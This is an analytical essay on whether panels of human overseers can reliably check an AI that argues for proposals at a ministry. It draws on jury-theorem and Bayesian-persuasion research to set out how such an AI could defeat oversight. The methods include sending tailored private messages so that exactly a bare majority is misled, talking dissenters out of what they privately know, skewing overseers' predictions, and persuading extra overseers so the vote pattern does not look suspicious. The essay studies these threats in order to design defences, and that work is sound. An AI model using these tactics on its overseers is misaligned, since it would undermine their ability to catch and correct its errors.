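Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects both this principle and Goldman's formal argument for it. One reason for doubt is that people can be careful about whom they follow. If a good judge of doctors always accepts her own doctor's opinion, her belief is still some evidence, because she might have chosen a different doctor. Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), defends the related view that a belief can depend on a source and still add evidence. People who rely on someone else's word can still watch for signs that the source is unreliable and compare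 what they hear with what they already know.

The ministry's overseers fit Lackey's description better than Goldman's. They all rely on the AI, but they can reject what it tells them, and three in ten reach the right answer after a misleading case. A second overseer agrees with the first 78 per cent of the time when the first is right and 34 per cent when the first is wrong, so by Goldman's ratio the second vote multiplies the odds that their answer is right by about 2.3. With independent errors it would multiply them by 3. Later votes add less, because each agreement also makes it more likely that the overseers are responding to the same misleading case. The fifth multiplies the odds by 1.19 and the eleventh by 1.14.

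Barnett (2019), in *Belief dependence*, proposes a test that explains this decline. The value of agreement depends on how far we should have expected the believers to agree before we knew what they thought. If it was certain in advance that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, hearing from all twenty should move us no further than hearing from one. And if the AI could talk anyone into approving any proposal, the ministry would learn from even the first yes vote only that the AI wanted a yes.

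### When agreement is too good to be true

In the last column of the table, eleven agreeing overseers are weaker evidence than one. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (*Too good to be true*, 2016) found the same effect in police line-ups. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. But occasionally the police run the line-up badly, perhaps by surrounding the suspect with people who look nothing like the culprit, and each witness then picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not.

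If one line-up in a hundred is biased in this way, and the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make us 95 per cent certain of guilt. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, when the odds of guilt are about 380 to 1. After ten unanimous witnesses they are about 42 to 1, which is lower than after three. Ten people with such unreliable memories would rarely all pick the same person from a fair line-up, so their agreement suggests a biased one. Gunn and colleagues note a similar idea in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, unanimously found them guilty of a capital crime.

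Further agreement lowers confidence when a shared failure produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. In the ministry's original example, a sound case persuades 80 per cent of overseers and a misleading one persuades 70 per cent, so each further agreement is still weak evidence that the case is sound. If the misleading case persuades 90 per cent instead, each further agreement is evidence that the case is misleading, and a few dissenters would be reassuring. A vote of nine to two would then give odds of about 12 to 1 that the majority is right, compared with 2.5 to 1 for a vote of eleven to nil.

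The ministry could use this only if it knew roughly how persuasive misleading cases are. To estimate that, it would need a record of past decisions whose right answers later became clear, and such a record may not exist for moral questions.

### Can better counting correct for a shared source?

Replacing a simple majority with a weighted vote can't help much if all the overseers make the same mistake. Kohli tried two established weighting methods on the AI judges. One weights judges by their past accuracy, and the other estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither ever closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

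Two more ambitious methods also ask each person to predict what the others will say. People who know something most others don't can often tell that the others will disagree with them, and their predictions show this.

Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed one such method, called pivoting, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). Suppose the exaggeration would really save 1,000 lives, but the AI has told every overseer 1,400. Each overseer also has private knowledge that is right on average, and gives it the same weight as the AI's figure. Their average estimate is therefore 1,200.

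Each overseer then predicts the average of the others' estimates. They know that everyone has heard 1,400, and they use their own estimate as their best guess of what the others privately know. The average prediction is therefore 1,300, halfway between 1,400 and 1,200. The predictions are closer to the shared figure than the estimates are, so the gap of 100 shows which way the shared figure has moved the estimates. The simplest version of pivoting moves the average by the same distance in the opposite direction, to 1,100, which removes half the error. If the ministry knew that the overseers gave equal weight to the two sources, it could move the average twice as far and recover the true figure. Palley and Soll tested pivoting in several studies and found it could significantly outperform a simple average.

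For questions with a fixed set of answers, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). It selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect most others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia. Philadelphia then gets fewer votes than predicted, so the rule rejects it even if most people vote for it.

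Suppose seven of the ministry's eleven overseers vote for the exaggeration and, on average, predict that 80 per cent of the panel will agree with them. The other four vote no because they remember a campaign that backfired. They realise that few people have heard of it and that the AI's case is persuasive, so they predict that 75 per cent will vote yes. The average prediction is 78 per cent, but only 64 per cent vote yes. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, and the rule selects it.

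Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested their rule on 490 questions, including ones about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority vote and about 24 per cent fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. This improvement still left most of the majority's errors uncorrected.

Both methods depend on some overseers keeping information of their own. If everybody accepts the AI's figure, they will all estimate 1,400 and predict that the others will too, so pivoting has no gap between estimates and predictions to use. Similarly, with the surprisingly popular rule, if the four dissenters voted no only because they were in a sceptical mood, they would have no special insight into how the others would vote, and any difference between the votes and the predictions would be noise.

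If the overseers know nothing about the question except what the AI has told them, and a misleading case is exactly as convincing as a sound one, their votes, estimates and predictions will follow the same pattern whichever case they heard. No formula applied to those responses can then show whether the case was sound.

An AI could remove private information that the overseers started with. If it mentions the failed campaign and gives each of them a plausible reason to disregard it, the four dissenters may vote and predict like everyone else. It could also distort the predictions directly. If it convinced the overseers that most of their colleagues would vote no, seven yes votes would be more than they expected, and the surprisingly popular rule would select yes.

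### Higher voting thresholds

The ministry could instead require more than six yes votes. How well this works depends on how persuasive misleading cases are compared with sound ones. In the table, the AI always argues for approval, and a sound case persuades each overseer with probability 0.8.

| Yes votes required | Sound case approved | Misleading case approved, if it persuades 70 per cent | Misleading case approved, if it persuades 95 per cent |
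|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 | 0.988 | 0.922 | over 0.999 |
| 9 of 11 | 0.617 | 0.313 | 0.985 |
| 11 of 11 | 0.086 | 0.020 | 0.569 |

If misleading cases persuade 70 per cent of overseers, requiring nine votes blocks about two thirds of the misleading cases but also more than a third of the sound ones. When nine in ten proposals are acceptable, this rule lowers the share of approved proposals that are bad from about 9 per cent to 5 per cent. The ministry might accept that trade-off if approving a bad proposal would do much more harm than rejecting a good one.

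If misleading cases persuade 95 per cent of overseers, a higher threshold makes approval less trustworthy. It rejects many sound proposals, because overseers tend to disagree a little about them, and lets through nearly all of the misleading ones. The share of approved proposals that are bad rises from 10 per cent with a simple majority to 15 per cent when the ministry requires nine votes, and to 42 per cent when it requires all eleven. A unanimity rule would still approve fewer bad proposals, because it approves fewer proposals of every kind. But more than half of the misleading cases would still win unanimous approval, and officials would probably trust those decisions most.

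## Can a panel be better off because everyone hears the same AI?

A common cause can spread right answers as well as wrong ones. If the ministry's AI knows more about vaccination campaigns than the overseers do, an hour with it may make each of them more accurate, and that could help the panel more than keeping their errors independent. The example with a ceiling of 0.9 leaves out how accurate the overseers would have been without the AI. If each would have been right only 60 per cent of the time, eleven of them with independent errors would have reached the right answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent after hearing the AI.

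### Deferring without losing independence

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, went further and argued that people can defer to the same adviser and still have independent errors. In his paper, the adviser is an *opinion leader*, someone who doesn't vote but whom voters tend to follow.

In his example, the leader is right 80 per cent of the time, and two voters would each be right 55 per cent of the time without deferring. If they defer enough to agree with the leader on 60 per cent of questions, their accuracy rises to 60 per cent each. Both are right on 36 per cent of questions, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so they are still independent, meaning each is no more likely to be right when the other is.

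Averaged over all questions, including those the leader gets wrong, the votes here are independent of each other but not of the leader. Dietrich and Spiekermann instead ask whether votes are independent given what the leader said.

Estlund also worked out when deference is compatible with independence. For the two to be compatible, voters who agree with the leader at least half the time and do better than chance must be right at least as often as they agree with the leader. Complete deference fails this test unless the leader is always right or always wrong. So does what he calls blind partial deference, in which people accept a fixed share of the leader's advice but can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose a newspaper's editorials are right seven times in ten, and a reader follows a random seven in ten of them. The reader is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, below the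 required 0.7. To reach 0.7, the reader has to know something about the newspaper, such as its blind spots or the commercial pressures on it.

This is a demanding standard for overseers. If they accept 80 per cent of the answers of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, they must be right at least 80 per cent of the time, which means rejecting at least half of the AI's wrong answers.

Even that may not be enough. In Estlund's example, the two voters always agree with each other when the leader is wrong. Their errors are independent overall only because they disagree unusually often when the leader is right. Estlund concedes that such a balance would be anomalous, and gives a second example in which the voters are supposed to be independent whether the leader is right or wrong, as well as overall. But in that example, both voters are right 23.75 per cent of the time when the leader is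 wrong, whereas independence requires 25 per cent.

No choice of figures would fix this. Suppose the leader is right with probability x, and each voter is right with probability a when the leader is right and b when the leader is wrong. If the voters' errors are independent in each situation, their overall covariance is

x(1 − x)(a − b)².

With a fallible leader, this is zero only if a equals b, meaning that voters do equally well whether the leader is right or wrong. An adviser whose mistakes mislead people therefore makes their errors correlated, even if they defer wisely. In Estlund's example the correlation is only about 0.01, so he is right that deference need not reduce independence much.

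### The good-leader paradox

Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their first model, each voter has a private clue that is right with probability p, and everyone hears a leader who is right with probability q. Voters know both probabilities, so when the clue and the leader conflict, a rational voter trusts the more reliable one. If q is less than p, everyone ignores the leader and Condorcet's theorem applies. If q is greater than p, everyone follows the leader, and the majority is right with probability q however many people vote. A very large electorate can therefore do better with a bad leader than with a good one.

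Real people don't switch so sharply from ignoring a leader to obeying one, so Cato and Inoue also consider voters who follow the leader with some probability that rises with the leader's reliability. In one example, voters who would be right 55 per cent of the time on their own have a 0.2 probability of following a leader who is right 80 per cent of the time. This raises their accuracy to 60 per cent, as in Estlund's example, but the theorem fails.

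The two papers are consistent. Cato and Inoue's voters defer either completely or blindly, and Estlund agrees that both kinds of deference break independence. The examples differ in how well the voters judge when the leader is wrong. The table assumes that voters' errors are independent given whether the leader is right.

| | No deference | Cato and Inoue's voters | Estlund's voters |
|---|---|---|---|
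| One voter's accuracy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy when the leader is right | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.625 |
| Accuracy when the leader is wrong | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Majority of eleven | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Majority of a very large group | approaches 1 | approaches 0.8 | approaches 0.9 |

Both kinds of deference help a panel of eleven and harm a very large electorate. In Cato and Inoue's example, a group needs more than about 85 voters before ignoring the leader makes it more accurate than sometimes following. The paradox is therefore a bigger problem for democracies than for small panels, unless the overseers are already fairly accurate without help.

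*Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) tested such a case in a laboratory. Committees had to decide which of two boxes held a prize. Each member received a private clue that was right 65 per cent of the time, and some committees also saw a shared expert clue that was right 70 per cent of the time. In theory, members of a fifteen-person committee should have stuck with their private clue 97 per cent of the time when the two conflicted, which would have raised expected accuracy slightly, from 0.887 to 0.888.

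In fact they stuck with it only 31 per cent of the time. When fifteen-person committees saw the expert clue, every majority decision matched it. These committees were right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for committees that never saw it. In seven-person committees, the expert clue made no significant difference. One reason may be that, in a questionnaire, only 40 per cent of the fifteen-person committee members who had seen the expert clue recognised that a majority of fifteen private clues would be more reliable than the expert clue.

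Anyone who only wanted their own vote to be right had good reason to follow the expert. An overseer with the same aim will defer to a more reliable AI, even when the panel would do better if its members did not. But the clues in the experiment came without reasons, and an AI that gives reasons might increase deference or give overseers something to criticise.

### How much influence can a large panel withstand?

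Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, extended the jury theorem to voters who differ in ability and also follow an opinion leader. Some voters may be unreliable or even malicious, and there may be more than two options. The theorem has two main assumptions about the voters before the leader influences them. Their errors are independent, and on average they are more likely to choose the right option than any wrong one, by a margin of at least Δ. Each voter then follows the leader with probability π. A very large group almost certainly finds the right answer if

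π < Δ/(Δ + 1).

The proof considers separately the cases where the leader is right and where the leader is wrong. The difficult case is when the leader is wrong, which gives a wrong option a share π of the votes. The remaining voters make up 1 − π of the group and favour the right option by a margin of Δ among themselves. The right option therefore wins if (1 − π)Δ is greater than π, which rearranges to the condition above.

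If there are two options and people are right 70 per cent of the time on average, Δ is 0.4 and the limit is two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. This is also the limit for copying a leader in a group of equally able voters. The limit doesn't depend on the leader's reliability, so a large enough panel below it can correct even an AI that is always wrong.

The panel may need to be large. To guarantee an accuracy of 0.9 whatever the leader's quality, Karge and colleagues' simplest formula gives a panel size of 29 voters if nobody follows the leader, 69 if each follows with probability 0.1, and 320 if each follows with probability 0.2. These are cautious upper bounds, and far fewer voters were enough in their simulations, but the steep rise shows that even influence below the limit can greatly increase the number of voters needed.

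*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) uses the same model to compare reducing a leader's influence with recruiting better voters. Suppose overseers are right 70 per cent of the time unaided and follow the AI with probability 0.2. By the paper's formula, reducing that probability to about 0.14 protects the panel as much as replacing its members with people who are right 75 per cent of the time unaided. When the AI is wrong, either change raises an overseer's accuracy from 56 to 60 per cent.

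### Comparing aided and unaided panels

Suppose unaided overseers are each right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right, depending on how often each overseer follows the AI without question.

| Number of overseers | Never follow | Follow one time in five | Follow half the time | Always follow |
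|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A panel of five overseers does better by following the AI than by ignoring it. A panel of nine does about equally well whether it ignores the AI or always follows it, and does best by following it occasionally. A panel of twenty-five does best by ignoring it.

*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) reports similar figures for a test of emotion recognition. Individual people were right 70 per cent of the time, and a group's most popular answer became perfectly accurate as the group grew. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well out of date, was more accurate than individual people, but combining many of its answers never raised its accuracy above 93 per cent. A group whose members all deferred to it would have had the same limit.

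### When unaided people share biases

The comparison favours large unaided panels because it assumes that their errors are independent. People who have never heard the AI may still share a misconception. Suppose each overseer has an 80 per cent chance of being right on four fifths of questions, but only a 30 per cent chance on the rest, where a common bias misleads them. Each is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is right 79 per cent of the time with five overseers and 80 per cent with nine or twenty-five. Under these assumptions, an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time is right more often than an unaided panel of any size.

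*Odds Law* points out, though, that a shared bias, like a misleading case, limits a large panel's accuracy only if it sometimes makes most members wrong.

*Rational Incompetence of Voters* (Cato, 2025) shows that people can be wrong together when warning signs are rare, even if they reason perfectly and nobody misleads them. Suppose that 30 per cent of the ministry's overseers would know of a warning sign if the campaign were going to backfire, and 10 per cent would think they knew of one even if it were not. If the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, an overseer who knows of no warning sign should conclude that the campaign will probably succeed. Seventy per cent of overseers will therefore approve a campaign that is going to backfire, and a large panel will approve every campaign. An honest AI that collected the warnings and showed them to everyone could prevent this.

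An experiment on cancer diagnosis suggests that AI help can make people's errors less correlated. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8 per cent of the time. Majority votes by committees assembled from their answers were right 70.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 75.6 per cent expected if errors were independent. With AI help during the task, individuals were right 75.5 per cent of the time and committees 82.6 per cent, much closer to the 84.9 per cent expected from independent errors. The AI seems to have corrected mistakes that people had in common. But it was a diagnostic aid with no proposal of its own to defend, so it resembles a good adviser more than an AI seeking approval.

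### Accuracy when the AI is wrong

These comparisons all measure average accuracy, but the ministry appointed its panel to catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the ministry could match that accuracy by accepting everything the AI proposes, so a panel that always follows the AI adds nothing.

The next table shows results for the panel of nine from the earlier comparison on 1,000 questions. The AI is right on 900 of them and wrong on 100.

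| How often each overseer follows the AI | AI errors the panel corrects | Right answers the panel overturns | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 89 | 0.90 |
| One time in five | 64 | 37 | 0.93 |
| Half the time | 17 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The first and last panels are almost equally accurate, but one corrects 90 per cent of the AI's errors and the other corrects none. Following the AI half the time instead of never makes the panel slightly more accurate on average, but reduces the share of the AI's errors it corrects from 90 to 17 per cent.

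The best panel depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing an AI error is ten times as bad as overturning a right answer, the panel that never follows the AI does the least harm, and the panel that follows it one time in five does about twice as much. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the panel that follows the AI one time in five is best.

These figures assume that unaided overseers do as well on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the others. They may do worse, because those questions may be hard for everyone or involve a bias that the AI shares with people. It is therefore more useful here to measure how people perform when AI advice is wrong than to measure their average accuracy. The correlation between errors can also vary with the kind of case. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models this by giving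 good and bad proposals separate correlations, since committee members whose errors are nearly independent on good proposals may still tend to approve the same bad ones.

Improving the AI can further weaken the panel's ability to correct its errors if, as Cato and Inoue assume, people follow a more reliable adviser more often. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and the nine overseers respond by following it half the time instead of one time in five. The panel's accuracy rises from 93 to 99 per cent, and it misses about 8 AI errors per 1,000 questions instead of 36. But it corrects only 17 per cent of the AI's errors, down from 64 per cent. If the AI's accuracy later fell back to 90 per cent and the overseers didn't notice, the panel would miss about 83 errors per 1,000 questions, more than twice as many as before the AI improved.

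## What changes if the AI tells each overseer something different?

The ministry's AI meets each of the eleven overseers alone, so it can make a different case to each. It could send them tailored messages, which are different private messages chosen together as parts of one plan. A public message is the same for everyone. Tailoring can let the AI win approval for more bad proposals, even as the overseers' errors become less correlated. The errors can become less correlated because overseers who hear different things have less reason to make the same mistake.

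The standard model of this is Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender tries to get receivers to act in a certain way by choosing what evidence to reveal. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and decides whom to subpoena, what to ask an expert witness and which forensic tests to run. The sender commits in advance to how likely it is to send each message if the truth is favourable and if it is unfavourable. The receivers know this policy and update their beliefs correctly, so the sender can't fool them about how reliable its messages are. It can still mix misleading messages with just enough true ones to persuade them.

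### A committee of three

Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, give a small example. A government proposes to ban cars on certain days of the year, and the ban passes if two members of a three-person committee vote for it. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance the ban would benefit society and a 70 per cent chance it would do harm. Members vote yes if they come to think the chance of benefit is at least 50 per cent. The government wants the ban to pass whether it would do good or harm.

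If the government says nothing, the committee rejects the ban. If it always reveals the truth, the ban passes 30 per cent of the time. A partly misleading public message gets the ban passed more often. Suppose there are 100 such proposals, of which 30 are beneficial and 70 are harmful. The government recommends "yes" for all 30 beneficial proposals and for 30 of the harmful ones. Members know that a "yes" is right half the time, which is just enough to win their votes, so 60 proposals pass. If the government recommended "yes" any more often, its recommendation would be right less than half the time and the members would ignore it.

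The government could instead speak to each member privately. The table shows what happens to the 100 proposals in two cases, one where the private messages are independent and one where the government tailors them.

| | Public message | Independent private messages | Tailored messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial, all three hear "yes" | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Harmful, all three hear "yes" | 30 | 6 | 0 |
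| Harmful, two hear "yes" | 0 | 22 | 45 |
| Harmful, one hears "yes" | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Harmful, nobody hears "yes" | 40 | 13 | 25 |
| Proposals that pass | 60 | 58 | 75 |

Kerman and colleagues describe a way to produce the last column. The government hires two economists. An honest one tells the truth to one randomly chosen member, and a partisan one reports to the other two. The partisan recommends "yes" for every beneficial proposal and for 45 of the 70 harmful ones. Members don't know which economist they heard from.

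The government misleads each member equally often in all three columns. A "yes" stays credible to a member only if they hear it about at most 30 of the harmful proposals, so the government can send at most 90 misleading messages across the three members. A public message misleads all three members about each harmful proposal that passes, although misleading two would be enough, so 30 pass. Tailored messages mislead exactly two members each time, so 45 pass. Independent messages waste many of the 90 because they sometimes mislead only one member, which is too few to pass a proposal, or all three, which is one more than needed.

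The same reasoning gives a formula for any panel. If the proposal needs k votes out of n, and each overseer starts with a probability λ that it is good, the best tailored messages win approval with probability

λ(n + k)/k,

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. The best public message achieves 2λ, however many overseers there are. For the ministry's panel, with six votes needed out of eleven and the same 30 per cent starting belief, tailoring raises the probability of approval from 60 to 85 per cent. If the overseers began at 36 per cent, the AI could get every proposal through.

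### Less correlated errors, more wrong decisions

The next table looks only at harmful proposals, where voting yes is always a mistake.

| | Public message | Independent private messages | Tailored messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each overseer is wrong | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Correlation between two overseers' errors | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| How often a panel of three is wrong | 43% | 39% | 64% |
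| How often a panel of eleven is wrong | 43% | 31% | 79% |

When the AI switches from a public message to tailored ones, a panel of eleven approves 79 per cent of harmful proposals instead of 43 per cent, which is much worse than any one of its members would do alone. Yet the correlation falls from 1 to 0.125, so by the formula for averages the panel's effective number rises from 1 to about 4.9. An official who relied on that measure would wrongly think that the panel had become much stronger.

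The correlation between overseers' errors can even be zero. If the overseers start out thinking that the chance of a benefit is one in three, the most effective tailored messages mislead each of them on half of the harmful proposals. Any two overseers are then both wrong on a quarter of those proposals, as they would be if their errors were independent, yet a panel of three approves 75 per cent of harmful proposals and a panel of eleven approves 92 per cent. A low measured correlation therefore does not prove that a panel is safe. Kaniovski had already shown, using three jurors, that a majority does worst when errors come in groups just large enough to decide the vote, and an AI that tailors its messages can produce that pattern on purpose.

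Vote totals would be more informative than correlations between pairs of overseers. In this model, every good proposal passes the panel of eleven unanimously, and every bad one that passes does so by six votes to five. In the biased police line-up, by contrast, unanimity was the warning sign. So an official who doesn't know whether the AI sent a public message or tailored ones can't tell from a single vote whether a narrow result or a unanimous one is more suspicious. A record of past decisions might help, but an AI that expected this check could persuade a few more overseers than it needed. Aiming for eight votes instead of six would still get 59 per cent of harmful proposals past the panel.

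### Requiring more votes

Raising the voting threshold makes tailoring less useful, because the AI has to send more misleading messages for each harmful proposal. If the ministry required nine votes out of eleven, tailored messages would get 52 per cent of harmful proposals through. If it required all eleven, the figure would be 43 per cent, the same as with a public message. A harmful proposal would then pass only if the AI misled every overseer, so it would gain nothing by telling some of them the truth.

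Requiring unanimity removes the AI's advantage from tailoring its messages, but a public message can still mislead the overseers. In practice, the requirement would also block some good proposals, because real overseers sometimes reject them, while overseers in this model always approve them.

### When overseers ask whether their vote matters

So far, the committee members have voted *sincerely*, meaning that each votes for whatever looks better given what they have heard. A more strategic member would ask when their vote could change the result. Suppose the government has tailored its messages and a member hears "yes". If the ban is beneficial, the other two have also heard "yes", and it will pass whatever this member does. If the ban is harmful, only one of the others has heard "yes", so this member's vote decides the result. The vote matters only when the ban is harmful, so the member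 should vote no. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

Members who think this way defeat the scheme, but the government can get around them by persuading one more member than it needs. No single vote is then decisive, so nobody has a reason to vote against their own impression. Kerman and colleagues prove that this is the best the government can do if sincere voting is to remain in every member's interest. With three members and two votes needed, it has to persuade all three, so it does no better than the 60 per cent it gets with a public message. On the ministry's panel, the AI has to persuade seven overseers instead of six, and the share of harmful proposals that pass falls only from 79 to 67 per cent. On very large panels, the need to persuade one extra member no longer gives any protection.

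*Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2023), a later version of the work, notes that when voters are strategic, the sender's best outcome is one in which everybody votes its way regardless of what they heard. This is stable because no single voter could change the result. Kerman, Herings and Karos find this prediction unappealing, so they concentrate on sincere voting.

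In a large election, a sender can exploit voters' reasoning about whether their votes matter. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study voters who each have some private information about which of two policies is better, and who differ in how much evidence they need. A few on each side always vote the same way. Without a sender, a large electorate almost certainly makes the choice it would make if everyone knew the truth. A sender can't change that by adding a public message or independent private ones, but with correlated private messages it can bring about any outcome it likes with a probability close to 1, including the wrong choice every time.

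To produce the wrong choice, the sender usually tells all the voters the truth. Occasionally, with a probability of one in n for an electorate of about 2n, it gives nearly everyone a message that contains no information, and gives a very few voters the opposite of the truth. The voters know that it does this. A voter who hears that policy A is better then reasons as follows:

1. My vote matters only if the others are evenly split.
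2. An even split is far more likely when most people have received the empty message, because they then disagree more.
3. If most people have received the empty message, I am one of the few who received a false one.
4. So if my vote matters, policy B is better, and I should vote for B.

Nearly everyone follows this reasoning, even when all the voters have heard the truth, as is usually the case. The worse policy then wins by a wide margin. Each voter's reasoning is sound because this margin makes a tie extremely unlikely when everyone has heard the truth. A false message is rare, but as the electorate grows, its probability falls much more slowly than the probability of such a tie.

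The result doesn't require the sender to know the voters' preferences, their private information or the exact majority needed. The sender also needs hardly any ability to commit to its announced policy. The electorate doesn't have to be huge either. In one of Heese and Lauermann's numerical examples, a sender gets eleven voters to choose its preferred outcome with a probability of 93 per cent.

The theorem shows only that the sender can succeed in some equilibrium, meaning a pattern of voting in which nobody would do better by changing their own vote. Heese and Lauermann prove that the same messages also allow another equilibrium in which the electorate chooses correctly. They give some reasons to take the equilibrium that favors the sender seriously. For example, voters told that A or B is better would vote against that message if they expected everyone else to vote sincerely.

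The manipulation also depends on voters reasoning about being decisive. If everyone believed their message, the election would almost always go the right way, because the message is almost always true. Heese and Lauermann find that the manipulation still works with 199 voters when 40 per cent of them vote sincerely, and they cite evidence that some shareholders vote strategically. But in Kawamura and Vlaseros's committees, most people followed a shared expert clue when strategic reasoning favoured their private one. The scheme with a partisan economist, which works on sincere voters, therefore looks like the more realistic threat to a small panel.

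### Should overseers compare what they were told?

The three committee members could expose the scheme by comparing messages. Nobody hears "no" about a beneficial ban, so a single "no" proves the ban is harmful. If the members pooled their messages and the government didn't change its policy, no harmful proposal would pass. Even a little sharing helps. Suppose the first member reads the second member's message and nobody else shares anything. When the government has misled the first and third members, the first sees the second's "no" and the proposal fails. The number of harmful proposals that pass drops from 45 to 30.

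A government that expected members to compare notes would go back to a public message, which also gets 30 harmful proposals through. When members compare everything they were told, the sender loses what it gained by tailoring its messages, but the members can still be misled by a case they all hear.

Kerman and Tenev (2021) give an even simpler case in *Persuading communicating voters*. A chief executive needs money from at least one of two investors, who both think the company has a one in three chance of being profitable. If it isn't profitable, the chief executive sends a favourable report to one investor, chosen at random, and an honest report to the other. If the investors don't talk, at least one always invests. If they show each other their reports, the chief executive can do no better than send both the same message, and the chance of getting the money falls from 100 per cent to about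 67 per cent.

More sharing is not always better for the receivers. A later paper, *Pitfalls of Information Spillovers in Persuasion* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024), describes a company that needs five of nine clients to buy a product. Each client initially believes there is a one in three chance that the product is good, and will buy if that probability reaches one half.

| Who sees whose messages | Company's chance of success |
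|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 93% |
| Four pairs share, one client is alone | 89% |
| All nine sit in a circle and see both neighbours' messages | 93% |
| Everyone sees everything | 67% |

Two clients who see the same messages always act alike. With four pairs, the company can therefore win exactly five buyers only by including the client who has no partner, and it can't mislead that client too often without losing credibility. Otherwise it has to win over six. In the circle, clients share more, but the company can again choose which five to win over. If the product is bad, it can tell two neighbouring clients so. Those two and the client on either side of them see the warning, which leaves five who see only good news.

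*Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a sender loses nothing when receivers share channels, as long as no receiver sees everything that another sees. A circle of nine meets this condition, because everyone sees something that each of the others misses. Very few channels are needed. With six, for example, eleven overseers could each watch a different set of three, and in principle the sender could manipulate them as freely as if it spoke to each one in private.

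The proof uses a technique from cryptography. The sender splits each overseer's message into pieces that are meaningless until someone combines the right ones. An AI that tried this in conversation would have to send its overseers what looked like gibberish, so the theorem describes the worst case rather than a likely one. The circle is more worrying because it requires only ordinary messages.

Haghtalab and colleagues ask how much a sender loses if some private messages leak. They first require that the messages remain persuasive whichever ones leak, as long as each receiver sees at most a certain number of the others' messages. If each additional supporter is worth more to the sender than the one before, private persuasion under this requirement becomes no better than public persuasion once each receiver can see a number of leaked messages that grows only logarithmically with the size of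 the audience.

Random leaks can do less damage to the sender. If several receivers leak their messages to one other person, the sender loses at most a constant factor, no matter how many messages leak. It can lose much more if the same messages go to everybody. These results don't carry over directly to a majority vote, where an extra supporter matters only if they complete the majority. But they suggest that a panel would gain more by circulating a few of the AI's messages to everyone than by showing many of them to one colleague.

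### Sharing transcripts but not verdicts

The ministry kept the overseers apart to prevent them from conforming to one another, which they might start to do if they met to compare what the AI had told them. An overseer who reports that "the AI convinced me" reveals their own verdict as well as the AI's message, and others may follow that verdict.

The ministry could share what the AI told each overseer without sharing anyone's conclusions. Each overseer would talk to the AI privately, and everyone would read all the transcripts before casting a secret ballot. A Delphi exercise also circulates ratings. Transcripts can still reveal opinions, because an overseer who keeps asking about public trust is probably worried about it. The ministry could reduce this problem by removing names and any remarks overseers make about how they are leaning.

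Circulating transcripts has a drawback even if it reveals nobody's opinion, because it turns eleven private conversations into something close to a public message. If the AI's most persuasive argument is misleading and only four overseers heard it, all eleven will now read it. Circulating the transcripts is still worthwhile if the AI has tailored its messages strategically. But it may do harm if the conversations differ only because the overseers asked different questions, since those differences were making their errors more independent.

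It is also a lot to read, since eleven hours of conversation at an ordinary speaking pace come to about 100,000 words. The ministry could instead appoint someone without a vote to compare the transcripts and report only the discrepancies. For example, this person might report that the AI told three overseers about a campaign that backfired and told the other eight that it knew of none. That would expose contradictions while keeping most of the overseers' information separate. But the ministry would then depend on one reader, and it would depend on the AI again if that reader used the same AI to compare the transcripts.

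Courts and local governments face similar problems. Haghtalab and colleagues note that American courts strictly prohibit prosecutors from communicating privately with individual jurors. Rule 2.9 of the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which states adopt in their own versions, similarly forbids judges to initiate, permit or consider communications about a case in the absence of the parties or their lawyers, with limited exceptions for matters such as scheduling. A judge who accidentally receives such a communication about the substance of the case must promptly tell the parties what it contained and give them a chance to respond.

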